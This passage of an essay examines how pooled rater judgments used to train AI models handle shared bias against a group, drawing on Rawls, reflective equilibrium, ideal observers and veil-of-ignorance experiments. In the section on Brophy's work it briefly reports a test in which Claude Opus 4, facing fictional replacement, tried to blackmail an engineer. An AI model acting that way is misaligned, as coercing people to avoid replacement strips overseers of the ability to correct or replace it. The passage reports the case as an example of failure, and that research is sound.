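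A method that weights raters by their estimated accuracy goes wrong when most of them make the same mistake. Suppose ten raters each judge the same 100 comparisons, 20 of which involve group C. They all agree on the other 80. On the 20, nine raters side against C because they discount its interests, and the tenth judges impartially and sides with C. The method will estimate that the nine are right every time and that the tenth is right 80% of the time, so it will give the only impartial rater the least weight.

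This happens because the method assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. On that assumption, nine people would almost never make the same mistake 20 times in a row, so the best explanation of their agreement is that they are correct. More comparisons of the same kind would only raise the probability that the method assigns to their answers.

Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, note that most methods for combining crowdworkers' answers assume a single true label with noise around it. They instead wanted to predict how a whole population would answer, using as few people as possible. They asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives. When people answered on an 11-point scale, a trained predictor needed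 about 54% fewer people than a simple averaging method to reach the same accuracy. With yes-or-no answers, it needed almost as many people as averaging did.

Developers who reduce a rater's strength of preference to "chosen" and "rejected" may be discarding information that would let them use fewer raters. But a more accurate estimate of a population's views also captures its prejudices more accurately. Estimating a population's views also gives developers no reason to treat a minority's answers as errors, which matters where people disagree because their values differ.

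### Models that outperform their sources

Language models combine many people's judgments without a formal vote, because they learn to imitate text from many authors. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that plain imitation cannot make a model better than everyone it imitates if the sources all answer the same kinds of question equally often. A perfect imitator's probability of giving each answer is the average of its sources' probabilities. Its expected score is therefore the average of their expected scores, which cannot be higher than the best source's.

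The result changes when the model stops copying its sources' variability, which developers control with a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the model picks answers with the probabilities it has learned. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always gives the most probable answer. If each source makes different mistakes, the most probable answer is the one most sources would endorse, so lowering the temperature amounts to taking a majority vote.

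Zhang and colleagues tested this by training chess models on online games played by people rated below a set limit. At a temperature close to zero, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and models trained on players rated up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. In the games the researchers analysed, the improvement came mostly from a few positions, which suggests that the vote was removing occasional blunders. If one weak player overlooks a threat to the queen, most of the others will see it.

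A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them. The researchers found that these players' moves were less varied, and suggest that the vote therefore had fewer individual mistakes to remove. The explanation is plausible, but they compared only three rating limits.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a stronger result with simulated sources. They created a large set of facts about fictional people and places and gave each of 100 sources its own version, in which only 20% of the facts were correct and the rest were randomly replaced with false ones of the same type. They then trained a small language model on text from all 100 sources. At a temperature of 0, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, while at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of its sources.

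Condorcet's theorem doesn't rule this out, even though each source was wrong far more often than right, because the theorem concerns two options and these questions had many possible answers. For a given fact, about 20 of the sources gave the true answer, while the other 80 gave a variety of false ones, so the truth could win with a fifth of the votes. If 30 of those 80 had shared a single misconception, it would have beaten the truth by 30 votes to 20.

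The experiment therefore shows how bad individual sources can be while the model still does well, if the sources' errors are uncorrelated. Abreu and colleagues built that condition into the simulation, but they say it rarely holds in reality because people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions about it. They also studied a second mechanism that does not require uncorrelated errors. If people write mostly about what they understand, a model can learn each subject mainly from those who know it. In further simulations, models did well in this way even when each source knew only a small part of the whole.

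Raters do not usually choose their subjects, but a developer could send each comparison to the people best placed to judge it. To reduce partiality, the developer would send most comparisons involving C to raters who judge C's interests fairly. However, the developer could not identify those raters by their agreement with other raters or by the method of Dawid and Skene.

Lowering the temperature, like the heavy optimisation that enlarged group A's advantage earlier, makes a frequent choice nearly certain. This helps in chess, where the most common move in a position is usually sound, but it is dangerous where most raters lean the same way. A vote can also only select an option that raters already choose more often than its rivals. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert. By the same reasoning, voting cannot produce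 a norm more impartial than any rater would recognise. Models may exceed a single teacher by other means, but those depend on how a model generalises, not on how many people taught it.

### Averaging over groups A, B and C

The example of groups A, B and C shows which kinds of partiality averaging removes. As before, raters from A and B add a point for their own group and subtract one for C, and every benefit has a true value of five points. The table gives the average scores for different pools of raters. In the last row, the developer has recruited raters from C, who add a point for their own group.

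| Pool of raters | Benefit to A | Benefit to B | Benefit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 70% from A, 30% from B | 5.7 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Half from A, half from B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| One third from each group | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.67 |

With 70% of raters from A, the gap between A and B is 0.4 points. Each rater alone has a gap of one point, so the pooled norm is more impartial between A and B than any rater. A pool split evenly between A and B has no gap. This supports the view, and it does not require any rater to be impartial or to know what impartiality would involve.

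Whether combining raters removes their partiality depends on who the raters are, not on how many there are. If the noise in one rater's scores has a standard deviation of two points, it falls to 0.2 points in the average of 100 raters and 0.02 in the average of 10,000. But the gap of 0.4 stays the same as long as 70% of the raters come from A.

Developers usually collect choices instead of scores, but the result is similar. The mixed pool picks A's benefit over an equal benefit to B 59% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those choices scores A's benefit 0.37 points higher. If the developer then trains a policy that starts at even odds, using a penalty weight of 0.1, the policy will pick A's benefit about 98% of the time. Pooling still helps B, because B's benefit now wins if it is better by more than about 0.4 points, whereas raters from A alone would require a full point.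 But when the two benefits are equal, a strongly optimised policy can look just as partial as it would without pooling.

Group C gains nothing from the first three pools. In the even pool, it is 1.5 points behind A and B, however many raters the pool has. The shared bias against C accounts for one point of that gap. The other half point would remain without that bias, because A and B each have raters who favour them and C has none.

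Recruiting raters from C until all three groups are equally represented narrows the gap to 0.67 points but does not close it. The groups' preferences for themselves then balance out, but two thirds of the raters are still biased against C. Closing the gap would require 60% of the raters to come from C and 20% each from A and B. A developer could calculate these proportions only by already knowing how strongly raters from A and B discount C's interests.

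## The view that reflection corrects biased judgments

Raters' judgments can become less biased even if the mix of raters stays the same. People sometimes discover their own bias when they notice that a verdict they gave conflicts with a principle they hold. Some philosophers have built a method of moral justification on such discoveries. They treat people's judgments as a starting point for reflection, so the norm people finally reach could be less partial than those judgments.

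### Principles drawn from verdicts

The American philosopher John Rawls described an early version of the method in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He asked whether there is a reasonable way to decide whose interests should come first when they conflict, and compared the problem to inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a belief. Logicians start from inferences that careful people accept and look for general rules that fit them. Rawls proposed doing the same with moral judgments, and Delphi's developers later cited his proposal as a precedent for learning ethics from people's judgments.

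Rawls began by defining competent judges. They need only normal intelligence, but must know the facts of the case and what an average person knows about the world. They must also be reasonable, which for Rawls meant following evidence, looking for reasons on each side, being willing to reconsider, and allowing for their own prejudices without assuming that these will always determine their judgments. They must understand the interests in conflict, from experience or by imagination, and weigh each as carefully as if it were their own.

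Rawls left moral opinions out of his definition of a competent judge. He wanted to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges' verdicts fit it, and that argument would be circular if people counted as competent only when they accepted the principle. He also refused to define competence by race or class, because he considered such definitions a mark of ideology.

Competent people can still judge badly when they are afraid or have money at stake, so Rawls also restricted which of their verdicts count. A verdict is a *considered judgment* if it meets seven conditions:

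| Condition | Rawls's reason |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for deciding either way | Fear gets in the way of justice |
| The judge has nothing personal to gain | So does partiality |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one | People have had a chance to think about such cases |
| The judge has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a say | Without the facts, a just decision is luck |
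| The judge feels certain | Verdicts that seem confused even to the judge are poor evidence |
| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way, at different times | It is unreasonable to trust a verdict on which competent people disagree |
| The judge does not consciously apply ethical principles | Testing principles against such verdicts would be circular |

Comparisons of AI outputs rarely meet all seven conditions. For instance, raters do not usually hear from the people an answer would affect, and developers who record only which answer a rater chose cannot exclude choices that the rater was unsure about.

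In the example of groups A, B and C, Rawls's conditions would remove some of the bias. Raters from A and B disagree about which of their groups should get a benefit, so the requirement of agreement rules out their verdicts on that question. The ban on personal gain would do more if it also covered gains to the judge's group. Only raters from A could then compare B with C, and only raters from B could compare A with C. They would still put C one point behind, compared with 1.5 points in an evenly mixed pool. Every rater shares this remaining bias, so these verdicts agree and pass Rawls's test.

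Rawls could reply that people who discount C's interests are not competent judges, because they do not weigh those interests as if they were their own. That seems right, but a developer would have trouble acting on it. Excluding raters for ranking C last would mean choosing judges by their conclusions, which is the circularity Rawls wanted to avoid.

### When a principle may overrule a verdict

Rawls next looked for an *explication* of the considered judgments, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them consistently to the same verdicts as the judges in every case. An explication does not have to describe what went on in the judges' minds. Goldberg's models of clinical psychologists reproduced ratings in a similar way, and so does a reward model. But an explication has to consist of general principles that ordinary people can understand, and the fewer the better.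 People can therefore examine it and object to it, which is much harder with the parameters of a reward model.

Rawls gave four reasons for accepting a principle. One is that it belongs to a successful explication, because the quirks of individual judges should cancel out over many people and many cases. This is the same as the argument for averaging, and it fails for the same reason, because biases that the judges share do not cancel out. Two others are that competent judges come to accept the principle after open discussion, and that it settles questions that had troubled them, such as when punishment is justified.

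The last reason matters most for correcting bias. A principle gains support if people feel on reflection that the considered judgments that conflict with it are wrong. Rawls's example was blame. People often condemn others for their character, although they also accept that nobody deserves condemnation for a trait they would have had whatever they chose. When someone points out the conflict, many people withdraw the blame. Rawls thought it desirable, though not essential, to explain how they had gone wrong, for instance through a factual error or "a narrow bias of some kind".

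Rawls also proposed principles that he hoped would pass these tests. The strength of a claim to a good should depend on whether the claimant has the need or want it satisfies. Hunger therefore strengthens a claim to food, but the length of someone's surname does not. People with equally strong claims should receive equal shares or, if there is not enough for everyone, an equal chance, for example by drawing cards. Group C would do well under these principles, because belonging to C is as irrelevant to a claim to food as the length of a surname.

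But suppose competent judges rank C last in every case. A principle that discounts C reproduces all their verdicts, while Rawls's principle of need reproduces none. The principle of need can then prevail only if the judges, once they see the conflict, feel that their verdicts were mistaken. Rawls's procedure can produce a norm more impartial than the judges' first verdicts, but not one that they would still reject after reflection.

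### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls made this kind of correction central to the method and called its goal *reflective equilibrium*. People reach it by revising their particular judgments and general principles until the two agree. In his 1951 version, the evidence was the verdicts of a class of judges, and principles overruled those verdicts only in exceptional cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the later version as one person working out their own views, any of which they may revise. Even firm convictions, such as opposition to racial discrimination, are only "provisional fixed points". The later version also counts general beliefs as considered judgments, so a rater's belief that all people matter equally is evidence alongside the rater's verdicts on cases.

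Rawls and Norman Daniels, who developed the method further, distinguished a narrow equilibrium from a wide one. In a narrow equilibrium, people find principles that fit their initial judgments and correct a few irregularities in them. A rater who consistently discounts C would probably arrive at a principle that discounts C. To reach a wide equilibrium, people must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. They may also use a device such as Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be.

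Daniels added that background theories need some support of their own. Suppose raters defend their low ranking of C by saying that people in C feel losses less keenly. If they believe this only because C's losses seem less important to them, the theory just restates the ranking. If they have to support it with evidence about how people in C respond to loss, they may find that the theory is false. Background theories can therefore correct a bias that every rater shares, if the raters look for evidence and accept what they find.

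A fully wide equilibrium would require people to consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this. In practice people consider only some of these, and the result may depend on which ones.

### One revision, step by step

Suppose a rater says that distance does not change how much suffering matters. Two floods have each destroyed a family's home, one near the rater and one abroad. The losses are equal and either home would cost the same to rebuild, but a charity has enough money for only one. The charity asks an AI system which family to help, and the rater prefers an answer that recommends the family nearby.

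The rater might first check whether the cases differ in some other way. Money sent abroad might be less likely to arrive, or the charity might have promised its donors that it would work locally. Either fact would reconcile the verdict with the principle. Without such a difference, the rater has to revise one of them. The rater could decide that the families have equal claims and that the charity should toss a coin, or could keep the verdict and weaken the principle, so that people may give some extra weight to those they live among.

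The rater can test the verdict by asking what produced it. If the nearby family's loss was simply easier to picture, the rater has a reason to distrust the verdict, because being hard to picture doesn't make a loss smaller. If the rater can point to something neighbours owe each other, such as help in return for help given in earlier floods, the weaker principle looks better.

Either choice has consequences for other cases. A rater who keeps the principle must decide whether it also forbids parents from favouring their own children. A rater who weakens it must decide how much extra weight neighbours get, and whether one home nearby could count for more than ten abroad. The answers might make the rater reconsider the original choice. The rater is in equilibrium when no case, principle or argument under consideration gives a reason to change anything further.

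This kind of revision can narrow the gap between C and the other two groups more than recruitment did. Suppose C is the distant group and all the raters come from A and B in equal numbers. If every rater keeps the principle and stops taking a point off benefits to C, the gap shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.5. Recruiting a third of the raters from C only reduced it to 0.67. If 60% of the raters keep the principle and the rest weaken it enough to leave their verdicts unchanged, the gap is 0.9. The developer does not need to know how strong the bias was or find any raters from C. Half a point of the gap comes from raters favouring their own groups, and removing that would take a separate revision.

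### Coherent prejudice

Reflection helped in this example because the raters already held a principle that conflicted with their bias. Raters who sincerely believe that outsiders matter less may have no such conflict, and reflection could make their prejudice more consistent.

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that the strength of a moral belief is no guide to its credibility, so fitting strong beliefs together might produce a consistent set of errors. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath later gave an extreme example, the judgment that killing at random is morally required. Someone could make this judgment calmly, with full information and nothing to gain, so it would count as a considered judgment by the usual standards.

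Peter Singer's objection concerns the origins of moral judgments. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it, although the numbers are the same. Singer argues that people react more strongly to the footbridge case because humans evolved in conditions where they could kill by pushing but not by switching a trolley's track. He thinks this difference is morally unimportant and concludes that such reactions deserve no central place in moral theory. A similar argument could apply to the tendency to care more about people nearby.

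Defenders reply that these objections apply mainly to narrow equilibrium. In wide equilibrium, Singer's evolutionary explanation is one of the background theories, and people who find it convincing can revise their judgments. Singer answers that a method that can accommodate every criticism in this way is "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon, a leading defender, largely accepts the description but thinks it less damaging than it sounds, because people using the method still may not decide in advance that a class of judgments is justified or should be excluded. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it offers little assurance about raters, because whether they correct a prejudice depends on which arguments they encounter and find persuasive.

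One remedy would be to screen out unreasonable judgments before reflection starts. Most defenders reject this, because deciding which judgments are unreasonable is part of what reflection is for. Baumberger and Brun propose instead that enough of the beliefs a person ends up with must have some credibility apart from how well they fit together. This would rule out a system of beliefs supported only by its own consistency. But to use this requirement against a prejudice the raters share, a developer would need an independent way to tell which of their beliefs are credible.

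Screening can also make a bias worse. Rawls suggested setting aside judgments people make hesitantly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who is still faintly drawn to equality and liberty. Discarding this person's hesitant judgments would remove the ones most likely to correct the confident ones. Similarly, a developer who kept only confident comparisons might discard the few in which raters hesitated to rank C last.

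Some evidence also suggests that reflection does not always remove arbitrary influences. A 2015 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced these effects. Defenders reply that people who know about such effects can try to compensate for them. But people can know that order influences a verdict without knowing which order produces the right one. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about whether reflection makes people more impartial, because order and wording effects are not favouritism.

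### Whether people who reflect end up agreeing

People who reflect carefully may still reach different conclusions. If raters from A and raters from B each reach an equilibrium that favours their own group, a developer who wants one norm would still have to average the two. Scanlon suggests that people who disagree should look for the point where their reasoning diverged and ask which of them made the better decision there. If both decisions hold up, he accepts that both views may be equally justified.

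To study the process more exactly, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model of narrow equilibrium. A simulated person accepts some sentences and adopts a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. The quality of the combination is

Z = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the sentences the person accepts. Systematicity is higher when the theory implies more from fewer principles. Faithfulness measures how much of the original judgments the person has kept. The weights a, s and f add up to one. The person first chooses the theory with the highest Z for the current judgments, then the judgments with the highest Z for that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process always ends and never lowers Z.

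The main example has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. Its rival, sentence 2, implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. One simulated person starts by accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are inconsistent, and ends up rejecting 2 and adopting 1 as the only principle. If sentence 1 is that distance does not change how much suffering matters, and sentence 2 is that it does, then reflection has corrected a biased belief.

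But by the same reasoning, someone who started with 1, 5, 6 and 7 would reject the impartial principle and adopt the partial one. In this example, reflection favours the principle that fits more of the person's other judgments, as a majority vote favours the answer that most raters give. A bias that affects only a few of a person's judgments is therefore easier to correct than one that affects most of them.

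Another simulated person starts with sentences 3 to 7, which are consistent with one another. Two final positions, one built on each principle, are equally good, and the program chooses between them at random, so two people with identical judgments could end up with opposite principles. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the person adopts sentence 2, rejects 4 and stops affirming 3. Sentences 3 and 4 contradicted nothing the person originally believed, but having a theory with a single principle counted for more than keeping them.

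With 500 random sets of initial judgments, the process reached the highest possible Z in 95% of cases. When the researchers varied the weights instead, it did so in 88%. A high Z means only that the judgments and theory fit together well and remain reasonably close to the person's initial judgments. How close depends on the weight f, which was only 0.1 in the main examples and works much like the penalty weight β in RLHF. Brandt also complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, which philosophers have rarely specified.

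In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used simulated people to study whether a whole group would agree. They described each case by a string of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a limit on how many features other cases may differ in. For example, a principle might cover the central case and every case that differs from it in one feature. For some cases, a simulated person has an intuition about whether the principle should cover them. When an intuition conflicts with the current principle, the person can change the central case, change the limit, drop the intuition or postpone the decision.

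The researchers designed the process so that everyone reached an equilibrium, then ran it with groups of ten people who did not communicate. When members of a group started with different principles, they ended with nearly ten different equilibria on average. Starting with the same principle reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it, and they moved further apart the more intuitions they had, because each conflict was another opportunity to choose differently. They converged well only when they also shared such things as the order of cases, a ranking of which features matter most, and a tendency to resolve conflicts in the same way. Sharing the same principle, intuitions and order of cases did not guarantee agreement.

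The model probably exaggerates the problem because its simulated people can never reconsider a case once they have classified it, so early decisions constrain all later ones. Real people can return to old cases, and they can talk to each other, which Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect would make them converge much faster. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, got a more favourable result with a different model, in which reflective equilibrium increased agreement but did not lead to a unique outcome.

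However, more agreement would not necessarily help C. Reflection could bring raters from A and B closer together on everything else but leave their shared bias against C in place.

### Idealised judges

If people's actual reflection is unreliable or incomplete, we might ask what they would conclude under better conditions. This approach, called *idealisation*, is much older than reflective equilibrium. Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) describes a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. He expresses his sorrow and sleeps soundly that night, although he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the thought of sacrificing all those people to save the finger. Smith argues that this is because people learn to see their conduct as an impartial spectator would, who sees that each of them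 is only one person among many.

Smith's example supports the claim that people with partial feelings can reach a more impartial verdict. But people learn to imagine an impartial spectator by living among others who judge them, so they may also learn their society's errors. Smith observed that custom had led even Plato and Aristotle to accept the practice of leaving unwanted infants to die.

Roderick Firth tried to remove this dependence on society in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine them all, has no interests or emotions directed at particular individuals, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. An act is right if any such observer would approve of it. These conditions exclude favouritism towards one's own child or country, but perhaps not a low regard for a whole kind of being, such as animals.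 An observer could have that attitude without favouring any particular individual, and it might count as normal if most people share it.

Idealisation can also start from the wishes of real people. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had developed further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Raters who care less about distant people but wish they didn't would presumably stop doing so. Raters who are comfortable with caring less might continue, unless more knowledge or contact with others changed their minds.

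All these proposals require someone to specify the ideal conditions. Firth chose the observer's characteristics. Yudkowsky wanted extrapolated people to be able to revise the procedure, but programmers would still have to write the first version and decide whose wishes to extrapolate. If group C consists of animals and the programmers extrapolate only human wishes, C's interests count only as far as humans come to care about them. In wide reflective equilibrium, ideal observers have no special authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people should use such a device only if it fits their judgments, so raters who disliked an observer's verdict on C could reject the observer.

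The order in which people learn and think may also matter. Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that simulated people drifted further apart when they considered cases in different orders. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a comment on an online forum, suggests that some people might never settle, because reconsidering old arguments would keep changing their minds. So "what people would want if they knew more" may not always have a single answer. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this by having the AI refrain from acting when the extrapolation is too uncertain. This is a sensible precaution, but its effects are not impartial if present arrangements already favour A and B.

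### Training language models as a form of reflection

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, the philosopher Matthew Brophy (2025) argues that developers of language models already follow something like Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. He compares a model's initial training text to people's unfiltered moral intuitions, and raters' preferences to considered judgments. Written principles and the model's learned behaviour correspond to moral principles, and the background theories include ethics, law, psychology and facts about the effects of AI. In his account, developers move towards equilibrium by training a model, looking for failures and training it again.

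Developers already collect preferences, some train models on written principles, and testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Brophy cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing replacement in a fictional scenario, tried to blackmail an engineer. The model's conduct in this unusual case conflicted with principles it followed elsewhere, and reflective equilibrium is supposed to expose such conflicts.

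Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Treating raters' preferences as considered judgments is generous, since few of those preferences would meet Rawls's conditions. Brophy also lists written constitutions as both principles and background theories. By Daniels's standard, a background theory should give a principle some independent support, which a constitution cannot give itself. Brophy acknowledges that the people who design the training do the reflecting. On Brophy's account, current language models have no genuine understanding or moral agency, so their outputs are not judgments that they hold and could reconsider.

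The most important missing part is revision in both directions. Brophy found that, as of May 2025, the constitutions behind Constitutional AI tended to be fixed during training, so when a model's answers conflicted with its principles, developers changed the model and not the principles. Anthropic had experimented with asking the public to help write a constitution, but Brophy wanted hard cases to be able to force changes after it was written. Brophy proposed that developers collect verdicts on cases from a wide range of people, measure conflicts between a model's answers and its principles, and have humans review the principles when a conflict persists. Brophy had not tested these proposals.

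If developers never revise the principles, they resolve every conflict like the one in the flood example by rejecting the verdict. This helps C if the principles treat its members as equals, but if the principles leave C out, training the model to follow them more consistently will not help C, even if some raters noticed the omission and objected.

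## The view that judges should be placed in impartial conditions

Supporters of a fourth view would change the situation in which people judge so that their partiality no longer skews their judgments. People would not have to notice and correct their own partiality, as reflection requires. For example, if one child cuts a cake and another chooses first, the cutter may still want the bigger piece but will cut evenly, because an uneven cut would leave the cutter with the smaller one.

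Rawls's 1951 tests for judges excluded verdicts from which the judge would gain. But raters with nothing to gain can still discount outsiders, as the raters from A and B discount C. Later proposals therefore also make judges imagine that they might be one of the outsiders, or expose them to arguments and objections from people who disagree with them.

### The veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, sex, talents or idea of a good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* compares this with John Locke's social contract, whose parties know all these things about themselves. Wealthy men can then use their stronger bargaining position, and the contract leads to a state that denies political rights to women and to men without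 enough property. Behind the veil, anyone who proposed such a rule would risk being one of the people it excluded.

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device but reached a different conclusion. Harsanyi's chooser knows everyone's circumstances and desires, but not which of these people the chooser will be, and assumes an equal chance of being anyone. If there are n people with welfare u₁ to uₙ, the chooser can expect

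(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

This is the group's average welfare, so a chooser who cares only about their own prospects will pick the arrangement with the highest average, as an impartial utilitarian would.

Rawls's parties cannot make this calculation because they do not know how many people in their society are rich or poor, so they have no odds. Their agreement is also permanent, so nobody can recover later from a bad bet. Rawls argued that they would guard against ending up in the worst position by following *maximin*, the rule of picking the arrangement whose worst-off members do best.

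Either veil would help group C. Raters from A and B who thought they might turn out to belong to C would have a selfish reason to give C's benefit its full five points, since taking a point off could hurt them. The developer would not need to know how large their bias had been. However, the veil corrects only raters' motives. Raters who wrongly think that people in C feel losses less keenly would still undervalue C's benefit, even while imagining themselves as its recipients.

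### Where impartial choosers disagree

Suppose groups A, B and C are the same size and a chooser behind the veil must pick one of three policies. The numbers are welfare points for each member of a group.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 8.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Harsanyi's chooser picks policy 1, which has the highest average, while a chooser who follows maximin picks policy 3. Neither knows which group they will belong to, so neither can be favouring their own. They disagree about how far gains to some people can make up for losses to others, and removing self-interest does not resolve that disagreement.

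Each rule has consequences that the other side finds hard to accept. Maximin prefers five points for everyone to 100 points each for A and B and 4.9 for C. Maximising the average would let C fall to any level, provided A and B gained enough. (Rawls's own theory is less stark than the table, because it guarantees everyone equal basic liberties before it considers income and wealth.)

Policy 2 does best under a rule that multiplies the groups' welfare instead of adding it, which gives 144, 243 and 125 for the three policies. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) describe this rule in *Intuitions of Compromise*. It comes from theories of bargaining and penalises inequality more than the average does but less than maximin does. When they asked people to choose the best compromise among health policies affecting three groups, people strongly preferred the policies that scored highest under this rule to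 those with the highest total welfare. The participants were not behind a veil, but they had no stake in the outcome.

The two veils also differ in what they hide, which matters when a whole society shares a prejudice. Harsanyi's chooser knows what everyone wants and counts all of it. Suppose each group has five points, and excluding C from a public service would take three points from C. A and B gain nothing material from the exclusion, but they dislike sharing the service with C so much that each becomes two points happier. The average rises from 5 to 5.3, so Harsanyi's chooser excludes C. Rawls hid people's actual desires from his parties partly to prevent this. He thought people should be able to use principles of justice to criticise existing desires, which they cannot do if those desires determined the principles.

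### Veil reasoning in experiments

People cannot forget their own class or nationality, so experimenters ask them to imagine that they have. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. The veil group first considered what they would selfishly want if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected by a decision, then gave a moral judgment on an ordinary version of the same case. A control group gave only the moral judgment.

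One case was the footbridge dilemma that Singer discussed. A participant who might be any of the six people involved has a five in six chance of surviving if someone pushes and a one in six chance otherwise. People who had worked through these odds were later more likely to approve of pushing.

*How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes another experiment, which concerned partiality more directly. Americans chose between a charity that would use $200 to cure two people of blindness in India and one that would use it to cure one person in the United States. The researchers promised to carry out one participant's choice with real money. Participants who had first imagined that they could be any of the people affected chose the Indian charity more often. They may have cared less about nationality or more about numbers, since the Indian charity would cure twice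 as many people. A choice between charities that each cured one person would have separated these explanations.

A later study came closer to measuring bias, because it compared people whose interests differed. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, described a hospital with one ventilator left during the COVID-19 pandemic. A 65-year-old had arrived moments before a 25-year-old, and whoever got the ventilator would live to 80. The researchers asked whether the doctor could acceptably give it to the younger patient. In the first experiment, with 414 people, 66% of the veil group said yes, compared with 53% of the control group. In a repeat with 1,256 people, the figures were 61% and 53%, and the researchers broke them down by age:

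| Participant's age | Control group | Veil group |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 or over | 33% | 62% |

The youngest and oldest participants were 33 percentage points apart without the veil exercise, and they agreed when they did it. Supporters of impartial conditions would hope for this result, but the finding of agreement comes from only 37 people. The researchers had excluded everyone who failed a comprehension question, which removed about 45% of the veil group and 13% of the control group. When they included everyone, the exercise still reduced the gap, from 32 points to 8.

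Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object that this kind of exercise tells people to be selfish and then offers them a gamble. In a version about self-driving cars, the option that saved more lives also gave the participant a nine in ten chance of surviving, so cautious people would choose it whatever their moral views. This fairly describes the first stage, but that stage is meant to elicit selfish choices, and the results above come from the moral judgments in the second stage. The 2019 experiments also included a control group given similar odds in reverse, with participants nine times as likely to be the car's passenger as one of the nine pedestrians. The impartial odds produced more support for saving the larger number. Martin and colleagues prefer to have people imagine being both a passenger and a pedestrian without asking for a selfish answer, and they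 found that this also increased support for cars that minimise deaths.

In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that such findings support consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results. But the ventilator case does not favour consequentialism over Rawls's maximin rule, because maximin also favours the younger patient. If the older patient gets the ventilator, the worst-off person dies at 25, and if the younger one gets it, the worst-off person dies at 65. Instructions that specify an equal chance of being anyone also already build in Harsanyi's version of the veil.

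### Choosing principles for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied the veil to the behaviour of an AI system in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They recruited 2,508 people for five studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping members of the group. The assistant could help the most disadvantaged players, or collect as many trees as possible by helping those in the densest fields. Only half the participants knew their own field when they chose.

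The table shows how much the veil increased the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged. For example, an odds ratio of 2.6 would raise a 50% chance to 72%.

| Study | Difference in design | Participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Participants harvested in a video game | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
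| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B", with charts | 235 | No clear effect |

The larger studies probably give the better estimate, since the range of plausible values in the first study ran from 2.7 to 37.6. The fifth study suggests that wording matters. The phrase "most disadvantaged" encourages people to think about fairness, while a bar chart labelled "Principle A" may not.

Participants may have helped the disadvantaged to insure themselves against getting a poor field. Weidinger and colleagues tested this in their first study by measuring attitudes to risk, which explained only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51%. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because people gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the worst-off will naturally call it fair.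 In the fourth study, participants behind the veil still favoured the disadvantaged players although they knew these were computer programs with no interests to protect.

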